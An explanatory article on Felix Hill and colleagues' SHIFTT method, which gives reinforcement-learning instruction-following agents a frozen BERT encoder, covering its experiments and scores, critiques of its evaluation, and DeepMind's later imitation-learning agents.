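# Felix Hill's work on giving instruction-following agents a language model trained on text

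## How a text-trained language model was built into an agent

An instruction-following agent is a program that receives a command in words, views its surroundings as a stream of images, and chooses one movement after another to carry out the command. In the late 2010s, researchers commonly trained such agents in simulated rooms by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a scoring program returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that this training requires millions or billions of interactions.

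Every practice episode needs a command, and training takes too many episodes for people to type them all. One of the tasks described below took 30 million episodes; at ten seconds a command, one person typing day and night would need more than nine years. Most simulators therefore generated commands from a fixed pattern, such as "Put a mug on the tray". These template commands take almost no effort to produce, but they contain few different words and no mistakes. A person may phrase the same request as "Keep the cup in atub", with another verb, other nouns and a missing space. An agent trained only on templates handles such natural instructions badly because it has not encountered most of those words.

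Felix Hill, Soňa Mokrá, Nathaniel Wong and Tim Harley of DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, proposed a remedy in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020). They used BERT, a language model that Google researchers had trained on books and Wikipedia, as the agent's language encoder, the part that turns a command into numbers. The agent then practised on template commands alone. Its best version carried out about 70% of people's typed commands on the harder of two tasks, close to the score of people new to the game. Success on a kind of input absent from the agent's own training is called zero-shot transfer. The researchers named their method SHIFTT, for Simulation-to-Human Instruction Following via Transfer from Text.

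Hill came to the problem from research on language. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Cambridge on how neural networks learn from unlabelled text and joined DeepMind in 2016, according to the biography in the slides for his 2020 lecture *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*. The same slides list a manuscript under review, "Robust Instruction-Following in a Situated Agent via Transfer Learning from Text", which was evidently an earlier version of the SHIFTT paper. By May 2020 the paper's title began with the word "Human".

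### Learning words from reward

In reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour is a policy, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in situation s. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less. Hill and his co-authors set γ to 0.99. A reward that arrives after 50 steps, about the length of a successful episode in their harder task, then counts for roughly 0.6 of its face value.

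Hill had already been joint first author of a study in which an agent learned its vocabulary this way from scratch. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in rooms with a few objects and gave it template instructions such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The agent received a positive reward for picking the right object and a negative one for picking a pink striped chair or a plain pink ladder. Each word in its dictionary was represented by 128 numbers, which had to be learned along with the agent's vision and movement.

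When trained on reward alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes. It began to learn words only when the researchers added prediction exercises, such as forecasting the next image or guessing a word of the instruction from the current view. With these exercises, the agent acquired what researchers call grounding, a connection between words and the things it saw and did. It could also combine words in new ways. Hermann and colleagues trained it on about 90% of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, and it followed instructions built from the remaining pairs. But all of those words had occurred in its training. A word from outside the dictionary had no trained numbers, so the ability to recombine words could not help with it.

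### What text training supplies

Text is another source of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that stand for words. Training on text can give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Luketina and colleagues gave the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which both appear near "venomous" and "exoskeleton". If a program that sorts documents by topic is trained with only "spider" as an example of an arachnid, it can still classify a document about scorpions correctly. Similarly, an agent that has learned how to respond to "mug" might respond the same way to "cup" if the two words have similar vectors.

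A Toronto group had tried this a year before SHIFTT. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a room built from the shooting game Doom, where the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and gave it instructions such as "Go to the green torch". They mainly studied a way of learning from failure, in which a scripted teacher relabels a failed episode with the command that the agent happened to fulfil. For one version of the agent, they used InferLite, a ready-made sentence encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and kept its parameters fixed. They then replaced single words in the instructions with synonyms from a list, such as "lantern" for "torch" and "column" for "pillar". The agent reached the right object in 66% of episodes, compared with 80% with the original wording.

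Hill and colleagues described this experiment as the closest to their own. It showed that similarity learned from text can carry over into an agent's behaviour. But the sentences were still templates with one word changed, and the agent only had to walk up to things.

BERT is a stronger encoder than a table of word vectors because its vectors depend on the sentence. In his lecture Hill gave the example of the word "face", which means related but different things in "the look on her face", "the clock face" and "face his demons". An ordinary table has one vector for all three. BERT computes a separate vector for each occurrence, using an operation called self-attention. The network multiplies each word's current vector x by three matrices of learned parameters to get a query q = xW_q, a key k = xW_k and a value u = xW_u. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words in the sentence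 and turns the results into weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to one. It then builds the word's new vector from the weighted sum λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …. In Hill's example, "the beetle drove off", a large weight on "drove" can move the vector for "beetle" away from the insect meaning and towards the car.

SHIFTT uses the smaller version of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which has twelve such layers, each with twelve sets of weights ("heads") side by side, and 110 million parameters in all. Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words by selecting 15% of the text units at random, hiding most of them, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. Because "mug" and "cup" fit many of the same gaps, this training pushes their vectors together. They also trained the network to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

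The units are word pieces, which need not be whole words. According to *Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024), a word-piece vocabulary starts with single symbols and grows by repeatedly adding the most frequent combinations. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Frequent words have their own entries. A rare or misspelt string, such as "toyvehicle", which one of the testers typed, is split into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary, whereas a dictionary of whole words would have no entry for it.

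None of this connects a vector to anything seen or done. In the abstract of a 2020 workshop talk, Hill called this missing connection one clear difference between BERT's understanding and a person's. In SHIFTT, the agent learns the connection through reinforcement learning.

### The SHIFTT recipe

The method begins with a language model, which the experimenter may train or simply download. Hill and his co-authors downloaded BERT.

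The next step is to define a set of tasks that the simulator can score without understanding language. The experimenter chooses a set of objects that people can name and a set of spatial relations, such as "on". For each relation s, the experimenter writes a reward function f_s(o₁, o₂) that is positive exactly when object o₁ stands in relation s to object o₂. The simulator has the coordinates of everything in the room, so it can check this with simple geometry. In each episode, the simulator draws some objects, picks two of them and a relation, fills the names into a template, and places the objects and the agent at random. The method covers only tasks whose success a program can verify.

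Hill and colleagues built two such tasks in a simulated room four metres square. In the "find" task, the agent sees two objects and a command such as "Find a pillow". It must lift the right object more than a metre off the floor and keep it there for five time steps. In the "put" task, the room contains a bed, a tray and three movable objects, and the agent is given a command such as "Put a mug on the tray". In both tasks, success earns a reward of 1, and lifting or placing the wrong object ends the episode with a reward of 0.

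The agent then practises using only template commands. Up to 250 copies of it act in separate simulations and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network and corrects for the copies running slightly outdated versions of it. The find task took about 7 million episodes, or one day, and the put task took 30 million, or about three days. The agent could not learn the put task in isolation, so the researchers mixed in episodes of finding the same movable objects and of putting one object near another. This let the agent learn the objects' names without having to complete a full placement.

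In the last step, people supply the commands. They see the room and type what they would say, and the agent receives their words in place of the template. The agent's network does not change further. Hill and his co-authors saw no reason in principle why the same four steps should not work for a robot.

### One command on its way through the agent

Take "Put a mug on the tray" in the simplest version of the agent. BERT breaks the command into n word pieces and returns one vector of 768 numbers for each, c₁ to cₙ. The agent averages them:

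e = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n.

The average is again 768 numbers long. It still depends on word order because each cᵢ reflects its place in the sentence, so "Put the tray on the mug" gives a different e.

Meanwhile the current image, 96 by 72 pixels in three colours, passes through a convolutional network, the standard kind of network for pictures. Its output, flattened into one long vector, is v. The agent joins e and v end to end and applies a single learned layer:

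h = tanh(W[e; v] + b).

Here W is a matrix and b a vector of learned parameters, and the function tanh maps each result to a number between −1 and 1. The output h has 128 numbers and combines the language and visual information.

Next, h enters an LSTM, a network with a memory that carries information from one time step to the next. Without this memory, the agent would lose track of the tray when it turned away. A further layer converts the memory's state into a probability for each of 26 actions. Nine of these move the body or the gaze, or do nothing. Nine more grip, either alone or combined with one of these movements, and the remaining eight spin, push or pull a held object. The agent draws one action from these probabilities, the simulator produces the next image, and the cycle repeats with the same e and a new v. A separate output estimates the reward still to come, which the training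 algorithm uses as a baseline for evaluating the actions taken.

The formula for h also shows how a synonym can work. Suppose a person types "cup" for "mug" and the average shifts from e to e′. Since tanh never changes faster than its input, the distance between the two results, for the same image, obeys

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ‖W_e‖ · ‖e′ − e‖,

where W_e is the part of W that multiplies the language vector. If BERT places the two commands close together and training has not made W_e very large, the memory receives almost the same input and the agent is likely to act the same way. There is a tension in this. Text may place "car" close to "automobile" but also fairly close to "bus", and the agent has to tell cars from buses. Training must stretch some small differences while leaving others alone, and the templates give it no information about which synonyms people will use.

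### Variants and comparison agents

That tension is one reason to put trainable components between BERT and the rest of the agent. In one variant, Hill and colleagues added a four-head self-attention layer on top of BERT and trained it along with the agent, so that the new layer could adapt to the task while BERT kept what it had learned from text.

Another variant applies self-attention across language and vision together. The agent converts each channel of the visual network's output into a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as a word vector, and feeds the word and channel vectors into one learned layer. The vector for "mug" can then draw directly on a channel that responds to mug-like shapes, whereas plain averaging combines the image only with the command as a whole.

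To find out whether context matters, Hill and his co-authors also built an agent that used BERT's word-piece vectors from before any sentence processing. These vectors behave like ordinary word embeddings. Their similarities had a rank correlation of 0.49 with human judgements in SimLex-999, a test set that Hill published with two colleagues in 2015. Averaging the vectors directly would ignore word order, so the agent first passed them through a small self-attention network of its own.

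Three other agents had no text training. One kept the averaging design but replaced BERT's output with a fixed random vector for each word piece, which isolates the contribution of BERT's output. The other two learned their language networks from scratch, one using whole words and the other using BERT's word pieces. Any difference between those two must come from how the text is split, which matters because people make typing errors.

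Some agents also trained with typo noise so that they could learn to compensate for typing errors before they met real ones. The simulator gave each character in a template command a 1% chance of being replaced by the character on a neighbouring key. "Put a mug on the tray" has sixteen letters, so about one copy in seven contained at least one wrong letter. The test commands stayed as people had typed them.

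### Why BERT stayed frozen

In all the versions with BERT, its weights were frozen, so training on the reward changed only the rest of the agent. This went against common practice. Devlin and colleagues had presented BERT mainly as a model for fine-tuning, in which training on the new task adjusts all the pretrained parameters. They had also tested frozen vectors on the task of marking names in text. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 out of 100, slightly above the 96.1 for frozen vectors from the top four layers together, while frozen vectors from the last layer alone scored 94.9.

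Hill and colleagues expected fine-tuning to do more harm than good in an agent. Learning to move and grasp takes a very large number of updates, and all of them would have come from template language, which in the put task has 19 different words. They argued that fine-tuning on such limited language would overfit BERT to the templates. An update that helps the agent tell "mug" from "train" may move the vector for "mug" in any direction, and training does not require the vector for "cup" to move with it. The two vectors could therefore lose the closeness that BERT was meant to provide, without reducing the agent's reward during training.

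The argument is plausible, but Hill and his colleagues reported no agent with a fine-tuned BERT, so they did not measure how much damage fine-tuning would have done. They considered freezing workable but perhaps not the best choice. They suggested alternatives, including knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, as a possible way for an agent to learn from text and experience at the same time.

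## What the find and put experiments showed

Hill and colleagues counted each trained agent's successes over 1,000 new episodes for each kind of command. The agent first received the template commands it had practised on, then templates with synonyms for one or both nouns, and finally commands in people's own words. Objects, actions and rewards stayed the same, so any drop in the score comes from the wording.

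### How the researchers collected human wording

In the find task, the simulator picked two objects from 80 categories and named one of them, so an agent that lifts an object at random scores 0.50. The objects came from ShapeNet, a collection of more than 12,000 3D models. Each category had at least twelve models, and "chair" had 167. For the synonym test, native English speakers supplied one replacement for each noun, such as "banner" for "flag".

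Forty people on a crowdsourcing platform supplied the natural wording. Each walked around a room that held a single object and typed what it was. The researchers told them to give a plain name with an article, such as "A kettle", rather than a description such as "A brown ball", and to guess if they could not recognise the object. The researchers obtained 30 to 40 names for each category, with 557 different words overall, compared with 82 in the templates. A test command joined "Find" to one of these names, so only the noun phrase came from a person. Some commands matched the template exactly, while others named the wrong thing, such as "Find a paper" for a pillow.

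In the put task, an agent choosing at random among three movable objects and two destinations succeeds with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 0.17. The paper's main text gives the total number of movable objects as ten, but its supplement lists thirteen. Thirteen is probably right, because thirteen object names, two destination names and the words "put", "a", "on" and "the" add up to the 19 different words that the researchers counted in the templates. If so, the entire training language for this task consisted of 13 × 2 = 26 commands.

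To collect natural instructions, the researchers showed people one movable object in red and either the bed or the tray in white. They told people to imagine asking somebody else to put the red object on the white one, to vary their language, and not to mention colour, size or any other property. The instructions people wrote contained 180 different words and many typing errors. One person wrote "Drop A Casio onto the bed" for a keyboard, and another called the train a tractor.

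These writers saw one movable object, but the agent had to choose among three, so the writers could not know which other objects their commands needed to exclude. "Put a toy on the bed" is clear in a room with one toy but ambiguous when all three objects could be toys.

The researchers released the human-worded instructions as a dataset. A later catalogue entry for it, *ShiftT* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2024), describes the instructions as training material, but in the experiments the researchers used them only for testing.

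### The scores

The table gives the proportion of successful episodes. "From scratch" marks agents whose language network was not trained on text, and "cross-modal attention" marks the variant that processes word and image vectors together in one learned layer.

| Agent | Find, synonym | Find, natural | Put, both nouns replaced | Put, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of objects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
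| Random word-piece vectors, averaged | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Word pieces from scratch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Word pieces from scratch, typo noise | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typo noise | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People new to the game | – | 0.75 | – | 0.69 |

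All the agents learned their tasks. On unchanged templates, they scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the find task and between 0.97 and 0.99 in the put task. The researchers suspected that the remaining errors in the find task came from the agent's small visual network, which may have missed the differences between intricate models.

### What text training contributed

The two averaging agents in the table differ only in their word vectors, which are BERT's output in one and fixed random numbers in the other. With random numbers, "cup" is no closer to "mug" than to "train", and the agent scored 0.49 on find synonyms, which is chance. The agent with BERT's output scored 0.77. When synonyms replaced both nouns in the put task, the agent with random numbers scored 0.15 and the agent with BERT's output scored 0.57.

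Scores in the find task look closer together than they are, because guessing already earns 0.50. Suppose an agent understands a fraction k of the synonyms as well as it understands the trained nouns, and guesses at the rest. Its score is then

s = k·t + (1 − k)·0.5,

where t is its score on the templates. For the averaging agent with BERT, t is 0.93 and k comes out at about 0.63. For the word-piece agent from scratch, t is 0.89 and k is about 0.18.

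Hill and colleagues concluded that substantial transfer from text requires vectors that depend on context. One of their agents applied a learned attention layer to BERT's word-piece vectors from before any sentence processing. The most similar agent applied such a layer to BERT's full output, which depends on context. When a synonym replaced only the object noun in the put task, the agent without context scored 0.57 and the agent with context scored 0.96. When both nouns were replaced, they scored 0.36 and 0.56. But on put commands typed by people, they scored about the same, at 0.55 and 0.54.

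The researchers also saw a small benefit from the context-free vectors. Their text compares the 57% that the agent with these vectors scored on object synonyms with 20% for the word-piece agent trained from scratch. Their table gives the word-piece agent 30%, and the table is the better guide because it sets out all the results together. An agent would score about 30% by taking any of the three objects to the correct destination. Another agent without text training, which used whole words and typo noise, scored 61% on the same test. The advantage of context-free vectors is clearer when the destination noun changes. The agent that used them scored 47% when only that noun changed, while agents without text training scored at most 36%. When both nouns changed, it scored 36%, compared with at most 17% for agents without text training.

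### Why typed commands also needed typo noise

Text training had much less effect on how well agents followed the commands that people typed for the put task. The three agents built on BERT's full output scored between 0.43 and 0.54 when trained without typo noise. The word-piece agent trained from scratch with typo noise scored 0.56.

Among four of the agents, the score was 0.42 with neither BERT nor typo noise, 0.43 with BERT alone, 0.56 with typo noise alone and 0.70 with both. BERT thus added one percentage point without typo noise and 14 points with it. However, both BERT agents also had cross-modal attention, which the two agents trained from scratch lacked, so the attention layer may account for some of the 14 points.

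Practice with typing errors is only part of the explanation, because typo noise also helped when the instructions contained no errors. When synonyms replaced both nouns, the noise raised the cross-modal agent's score from 0.47 to 0.70. Hill and colleagues suggested that the learned attention layers had overfitted to the template language and that the noise reduced this. An agent that often sees "mug" misspelled as "nug" in training cannot rely on one exact set of numbers for the word, which may also help it respond correctly to "cup", whose numbers are slightly different. But when only the object noun was replaced, the noise lowered the same agent's score from 0.93 to 0.88.

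In the find task, typo noise brought agents without text training close to the others. On natural names, the whole-word agent with noise scored 0.70, and the best BERT agent scored 0.76. One likely reason is that people often typed the same noun the template used, so knowing synonyms mattered less.

Splitting text into word pieces had a smaller effect. For agents trained from scratch without typo noise, it raised the score on instructions worded by humans from 0.61 to 0.66 in the find task and from 0.36 to 0.42 in the put task.

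### Two unfamiliar nouns in one command

The put task also shows whether errors on separate words add up in a simple way. The averaging agent with BERT succeeded in 0.94 of episodes with a new object noun and in 0.74 with a new destination noun. If the two kinds of error were independent, its score with both nouns replaced would be about

0.94 × 0.74 ≈ 0.70.

The observed score was 0.57. With 1,000 episodes in each test, sampling error in this comparison is about two points, so it cannot explain the 13-point gap. One possible cause is the averaging. Both replacements shift the same average, and BERT also computes the vectors of the unchanged words from their new neighbours. The agent could tolerate either shift alone but may have failed with both together.

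For the cross-modal agent with typo noise, the same calculation gives 0.88 × 0.79 ≈ 0.70, which matches its actual score. It did better with two new nouns because it handled destinations better and did not have this extra loss.

However, the destination scores depend on very few words. The paper lists one synonym for each destination, "box" for the tray and "mattress" for the bed, although its worked example uses "bunk" instead of "mattress". An agent that always understood one of the two and guessed at the other would score about 0.75, close to the averaging agent's 0.74. A thousand episodes precisely measure how an agent responds to those two words, but two words are a poor sample of what people might call a bed or a tray.

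### Problems in the synonym lists

Some replacements in the find task are not synonyms. Hill and colleagues' published list pairs "vase" with "flute", "switch" with "flower" and "television receiver" with "aerial". An agent with a perfect command of English could fail on these pairs, so they probably make text training look slightly less useful than it was.

A larger group, 22 of the 80 nouns, has a different fault: the replacement is the trained name of another category. For example, "pencil" becomes "pen", "pen" becomes "pencil", and "bench" becomes "chair". The agent has already learned from images what a pen is. When it receives "Find a pen" in a room with a pencil and a sofa, it may choose the pencil because pencils look like pens, without any help from text. If the room has a pen instead of the sofa, an agent that obeys the command gets no reward. These 22 items therefore do not isolate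 knowledge carried over from text.

The put list has fewer such cases, but it replaces "helicopter" with "airplane" even though a plane is also one of the movable objects. This matters only when both are in the room, which happens in about one in six of the episodes where the helicopter is the target.

### Were the best agents as good as people?

To estimate human performance, Hill and colleagues had five new testers play the game and follow the typed commands. The testers scored 0.75 on the find task and 0.69 on the put task, and the best agents scored 0.76 and 0.70. The researchers inferred that these agents "must be performing close to perfectly" whenever the command gave them a reasonable chance.

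Some commands named the wrong object or could refer to several, so no player could reliably follow them. The researchers saw testers fail because of these commands, and also because the car and the bus looked alike. Testers rarely lost control of an object.

But the human scores are rough. The paper mentions twenty episodes, which can't be the total, because each episode would then count for 0.05 and a score of 0.69 would be impossible. The score does fit twenty episodes for each of the five testers, or 100 in all. A 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.60 to 0.78, and differences between the testers would widen it. People could be anywhere from eight points better than the best agent to ten points worse. For a human baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who work under the same conditions as the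 system.

Adding more testers would not resolve this, because the agent and the testers could have the same average score and still fail on different episodes. If their failures were unrelated, the agent would fail where people succeed in 0.30 × 0.69, or about 21%, of all episodes. The conclusion about near-perfect performance requires that both fail on mostly the same episodes. Hill and his co-authors reported only averages, which cannot show whether they do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) describes a suitable test, called error consistency, which checks whether two decision-makers agree on individual trials more often than their scores alone would predict.

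The agent and the testers were also likely to fail in different ways. The agent had practised with these thirteen objects for millions of episodes and had learned to tell the car from the bus, while the testers knew English but were new to the objects.

The synonym test is more direct evidence against a ceiling. Its commands contain no typing errors and no wrong guesses about what an object is. The best agent scored 0.98 on the original templates and 0.70 when synonyms replaced both nouns. Faulty synonyms explain little of that loss, since a person told to "put a cup on the box" in a room with a bed and a tray would presumably choose the tray. The researchers reported no human score for this test, but the agent evidently had room to improve on ordinary vocabulary.

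### How far the results can be trusted

The captions to the tables and supplementary charts describe averages over 1,000 episodes and mention no repeated training runs. Testing one trained agent over many episodes does not show how much the score would change if the researchers trained it again. In reinforcement learning, that change can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices. The averages of two groups of five runs differed significantly.

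Small differences between the agents therefore deserve little weight. This applies to the difference between 0.54 and 0.56 on typed put commands, and to the difference on the same commands between the agent trained on both tasks, which scored 0.66, and the specialist, which scored 0.70. The evidence that BERT helps with synonyms is much stronger, because the benefit is large and appears in several designs and in both tasks.

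Later experiments provide evidence on two choices that the researchers did not test. They had frozen BERT because they expected fine-tuning to damage it. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that played text games with a frozen language model kept their scores when paraphrases or synonyms replaced the original descriptions, while agents with fine-tuned models were less robust. The researchers also thought that other encoders might work better than BERT. A robot experiment in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) supports this. On paraphrases absent from training, the success rate was 47.8% with frozen BERT and 55.6% with the newer encoder NeoBERT, also frozen. Fine-tuning NeoBERT barely changed its success rate on those paraphrases (55.1%), so the harm from fine-tuning may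 depend on the task.

A simpler method might also have done well. A month before the SHIFTT paper, Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, proposed translating each human sentence into the nearest template before passing it to the trained system. They averaged BERT's vectors for the human sentence x and for every template x̃, and chose

π(x) = argmin δ(embed(x), embed(x̃)),

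where embed is the average and δ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. In a grid-world navigation task, this outperformed a standard model fine-tuned on human instructions. The put task would have required a comparison with only 26 templates, and the agent would then have received a command it knew. The translation ignores the room, however. If someone calls the train a tractor, SHIFTT can in principle use the fact that a train is present and a car is not. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how much this advantage is worth.

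The rules for the human writers also limited the test by excluding colours, sizes and descriptions, and the put commands all expressed the same kind of request. Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, tried the same transfer with larger language models and less restricted wording. They fine-tuned the models on template instructions for placing shapes on a grid, then tested them on instructions people had written, such as "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge". On simple arrangements, the best model built 78% correctly, compared with 98% for people. On arrangements with repeated objects, where a phrase could refer to several of them, the best model built 25% correctly, compared with 76% for people.

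## How DeepMind's interactive agents learned language from people

Hill and his three co-authors used people's own wording only to test their SHIFTT agents. Seven months later, in December 2020, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues) described DeepMind's next instruction-following agents, which learned from recordings of people giving each other instructions in a simulated playroom.

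All four SHIFTT authors are listed as contributors to the paper. Hill and Wong were leads on the simulated environment, Harley worked on data, tasks and engineering, and Mokrá worked on the agents and experiments. The paper cites the 2019 SHIFTT manuscript among several earlier studies of language in simulated 3D worlds. According to Abramson and colleagues, most of those studies covered a narrower range of behaviour and had agents that did not speak.

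The new agents did not use the earlier text-trained encoder. Instead, they learned a vector of 512 numbers for each word from scratch and used the same vectors to read words and to choose words to say. Their vocabulary of about 550 words consisted of the 500 most frequent words in a sample of the recordings and some words needed for automated tests. Every other word was replaced with a single "unknown" token.

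Before that step, a program tried to repair spelling. If a word was not in the vocabulary, the program looked for a vocabulary word with a similarity of at least 0.5 on a standard measure,

similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of letters that match in order and T is the total number of letters in both words. "Nug" and "mug" score 4/6, so this method can fix the kind of error that typo noise was meant for. But it compares only letters. "Locomotive" scores 4/15 with "train" and 8/14 with "move", so a synonym missing from the vocabulary could even turn into an unrelated word.

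### Learning from recorded play

The playroom was L-shaped and contained toys and furniture with random positions and colours. Two people played together for up to two minutes. One of them, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed an instruction for the other, the solver, to carry out. In one episode the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard beside the same table. Abramson and colleagues counted this as a success, but a program that checked for the aeroplane would have recorded a failure.

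The researchers collected 610,608 episodes with 320,144 distinct setter utterances. For comparison, the templates for SHIFTT's put task produce fewer than 30 commands. The researchers described the recordings as about two years of interaction. The episodes averaged 55 seconds, which adds up to only about 1.06 years, so they probably counted both players' time.

The basic training method was behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to predict what the person did at each step. For a batch of B recorded episodes, training minimises

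L = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ ln π(aₙₜ | oₙ,≤ₜ),

where aₙₜ is the person's action at step t of episode n and oₙ,≤ₜ is everything the person had seen and read by then. The loss is small when the agent gives high probabilities to the actions that people took. This requires no reward and no trial and error. The weakness shows when the agent acts by itself. A small mistake can lead to a situation that is missing from the recordings, where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the episode's length.

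Abramson and colleagues therefore added two kinds of training. Auxiliary losses are extra prediction exercises, similar in purpose to those in Hill's 2017 study with Hermann. In one, the agent judged whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. In another, it judged whether a particular coloured object was in view, and the simulator supplied the correct answer.

The other addition was a learned reward. A separate network, the discriminator, received short sequences of images and words and estimated the probability D that they came from a human player and not from the agent. The agent's reward was

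r = −ln(1 − D).

A sequence with D = 0.5 receives a reward of about 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 receives about 2.3. The agent could now learn by trial and error to return to situations typical of human play. In practice episodes, one copy of the agent gave instructions and another followed them. In the full method, half of these episodes instead replayed a human setter's recorded actions, because the untrained agent's instructions were often impossible to carry out.

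In a simpler experiment, the researchers used 40,498 successful human episodes to train agents to put a named object on a bed. Combining cloning with the learned reward and auxiliary losses worked best. An agent trained with the learned reward and auxiliary losses but no cloning did not improve on its random starting point, and one trained with cloning alone carried objects to the bed but chose them at random.

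### How well the agents followed people

Human raters watched the trained agents respond to recorded instructions and questions, and judged whether each response was correct. The agent trained by cloning alone succeeded in 20% of episodes. Auxiliary losses raised this to 37%, the learned reward to 47%, and the replayed human setters to 57%. In live play with people, the agent trained with the full method succeeded 59% of the time. Raters judged human solvers successful more than 90% of the time.

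These figures depend on human opinion, but the raters were fairly consistent. About 88% of individual ratings of the best agent agreed with the majority. The researchers trained each version only twice, using automated tests to choose which run to evaluate, but the gaps between the versions are large. The 59% is not comparable with the best SHIFTT agent's 70% on typed put commands, because the playroom agents also had to count objects, answer questions and arrange things in rows.

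Abramson and colleagues also tested whether an agent could combine familiar words in a new way. They picked one combination at random, orange ducks, and removed from the training data every episode with an orange duck in the room, about 23,000, even if nobody had mentioned the duck. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours stayed in the data. They trained an agent on the rest, then put it in rooms with an orange duck and told it to "Lift an orange duck" or asked it "What colour is the duck?" It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

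This result extends the 2017 one on unseen pairs of colours and shapes to messier human language, though for only one pair. The ability differs from the one BERT gave the SHIFTT agents. "Orange" and "duck" were both frequent in training, so the experiment does not show what the agent would do with a word no player had used.

### MIA and words outside the recordings

The same group came closer to that question a year later. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) presented MIA, an agent that operated in a simulated house with several rooms. Hill, Harley and Wong contributed again, and this paper also cites the 2019 SHIFTT manuscript. MIA had a vocabulary of 4,000 subwords, which it could combine into rarer words, but it still learned their vectors from scratch.

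Counting each five-minute episode once, the recordings came to 2.94 years of play, nearly three times as much as the earlier ones by the same measure. The researchers simplified the training by dropping the learned reward and all information taken from inside the simulator. They kept behavioural cloning and the exercise of matching images to instructions. MIA also planned eight movements at a time instead of one, which improved its performance.

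The abstract gives MIA's success rate with people as 75%, but the results section gives it as "over 70%", or 75% of the human rate. These figures are consistent if people succeeded about 93% of the time, so the abstract's 75% is probably MIA's rate relative to the human rate, not its raw success rate. The players cooperated with the agent and did not try to make it fail.

To test MIA on new vocabulary, the researchers added a drum, which was absent from the original recordings. MIA needed further training on recordings of people using the drum, and less than 12 hours of them brought it to its final performance. For the new command "to clear" a table or shelf, which MIA could not carry out before this training, about one hour was enough. The researchers concluded that their agents "do not generalize zero-shot to new nouns or verbs".

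SHIFTT's synonym tests were easier in one respect, because they gave new names to objects the agent already knew, whereas the drum was new to MIA in both name and appearance. Still, MIA had no text-trained encoder to relate an unfamiliar word to a familiar one. The researchers noted that MIA's language was far more limited than that of systems trained on text from the web.

### What each method costs

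SHIFTT needs a programmed reward for every kind of task but no recordings of people. Its agent practised the put task for 30 million episodes, more than a hundred times the number of recordings in MIA's training set. Those episodes were short and needed only computing time. MIA's recordings took nearly three years of play by pairs of people, or almost six years of individual working time.

Imitation covers tasks that no program can score. One of the instructions in MIA's world was "Bring food to the table so that we can eat", and it is hard to define success at that task as a function of the objects' coordinates. The MIA researchers found that even simple tasks are hard to score. A rule that suits a mug, such as SHIFTT's one-metre height for lifting, may not suit a table. If someone asks for an object's colour, "blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be acceptable answers. Correcting the scoring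 rule for counting questions changed the measured score by up to 30%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a faulty rule like this would have learned the rule's errors.

Abramson and colleagues pointed out that imitation copies people's errors along with their skill, and that their recordings contained misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention. They saw imitation as a way to make agents competent enough for people to improve them through feedback. Starting with feedback alone would be very slow. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge must watch about a thousand before seeing a success to reward.

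An agent that learns from recorded play can also have a text-trained encoder, and later systems combined the two methods.

### The argument for grounding

The researchers had a theoretical reason for collecting so much behaviour when text was plentiful. They cited a 2019 paper, *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, in which McClelland, Hill and colleagues argued that language is one part of a larger system for understanding situations. The paper appeared in a journal in 2020 as *Placing language in an integrated understanding system*.

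McClelland and colleagues used "situation" to mean a collection of things, their properties and relations, and the ways they change. Understanding a situation means building a representation of it, which may be incomplete or wrong. They give this example: "John spread jam on some bread. The knife had been dipped in poison." A reader infers that the bread is poisonous, although neither sentence mentions this. The inference is about the knife and the bread rather than the words for them, and a viewer could draw the same conclusion from a silent film.

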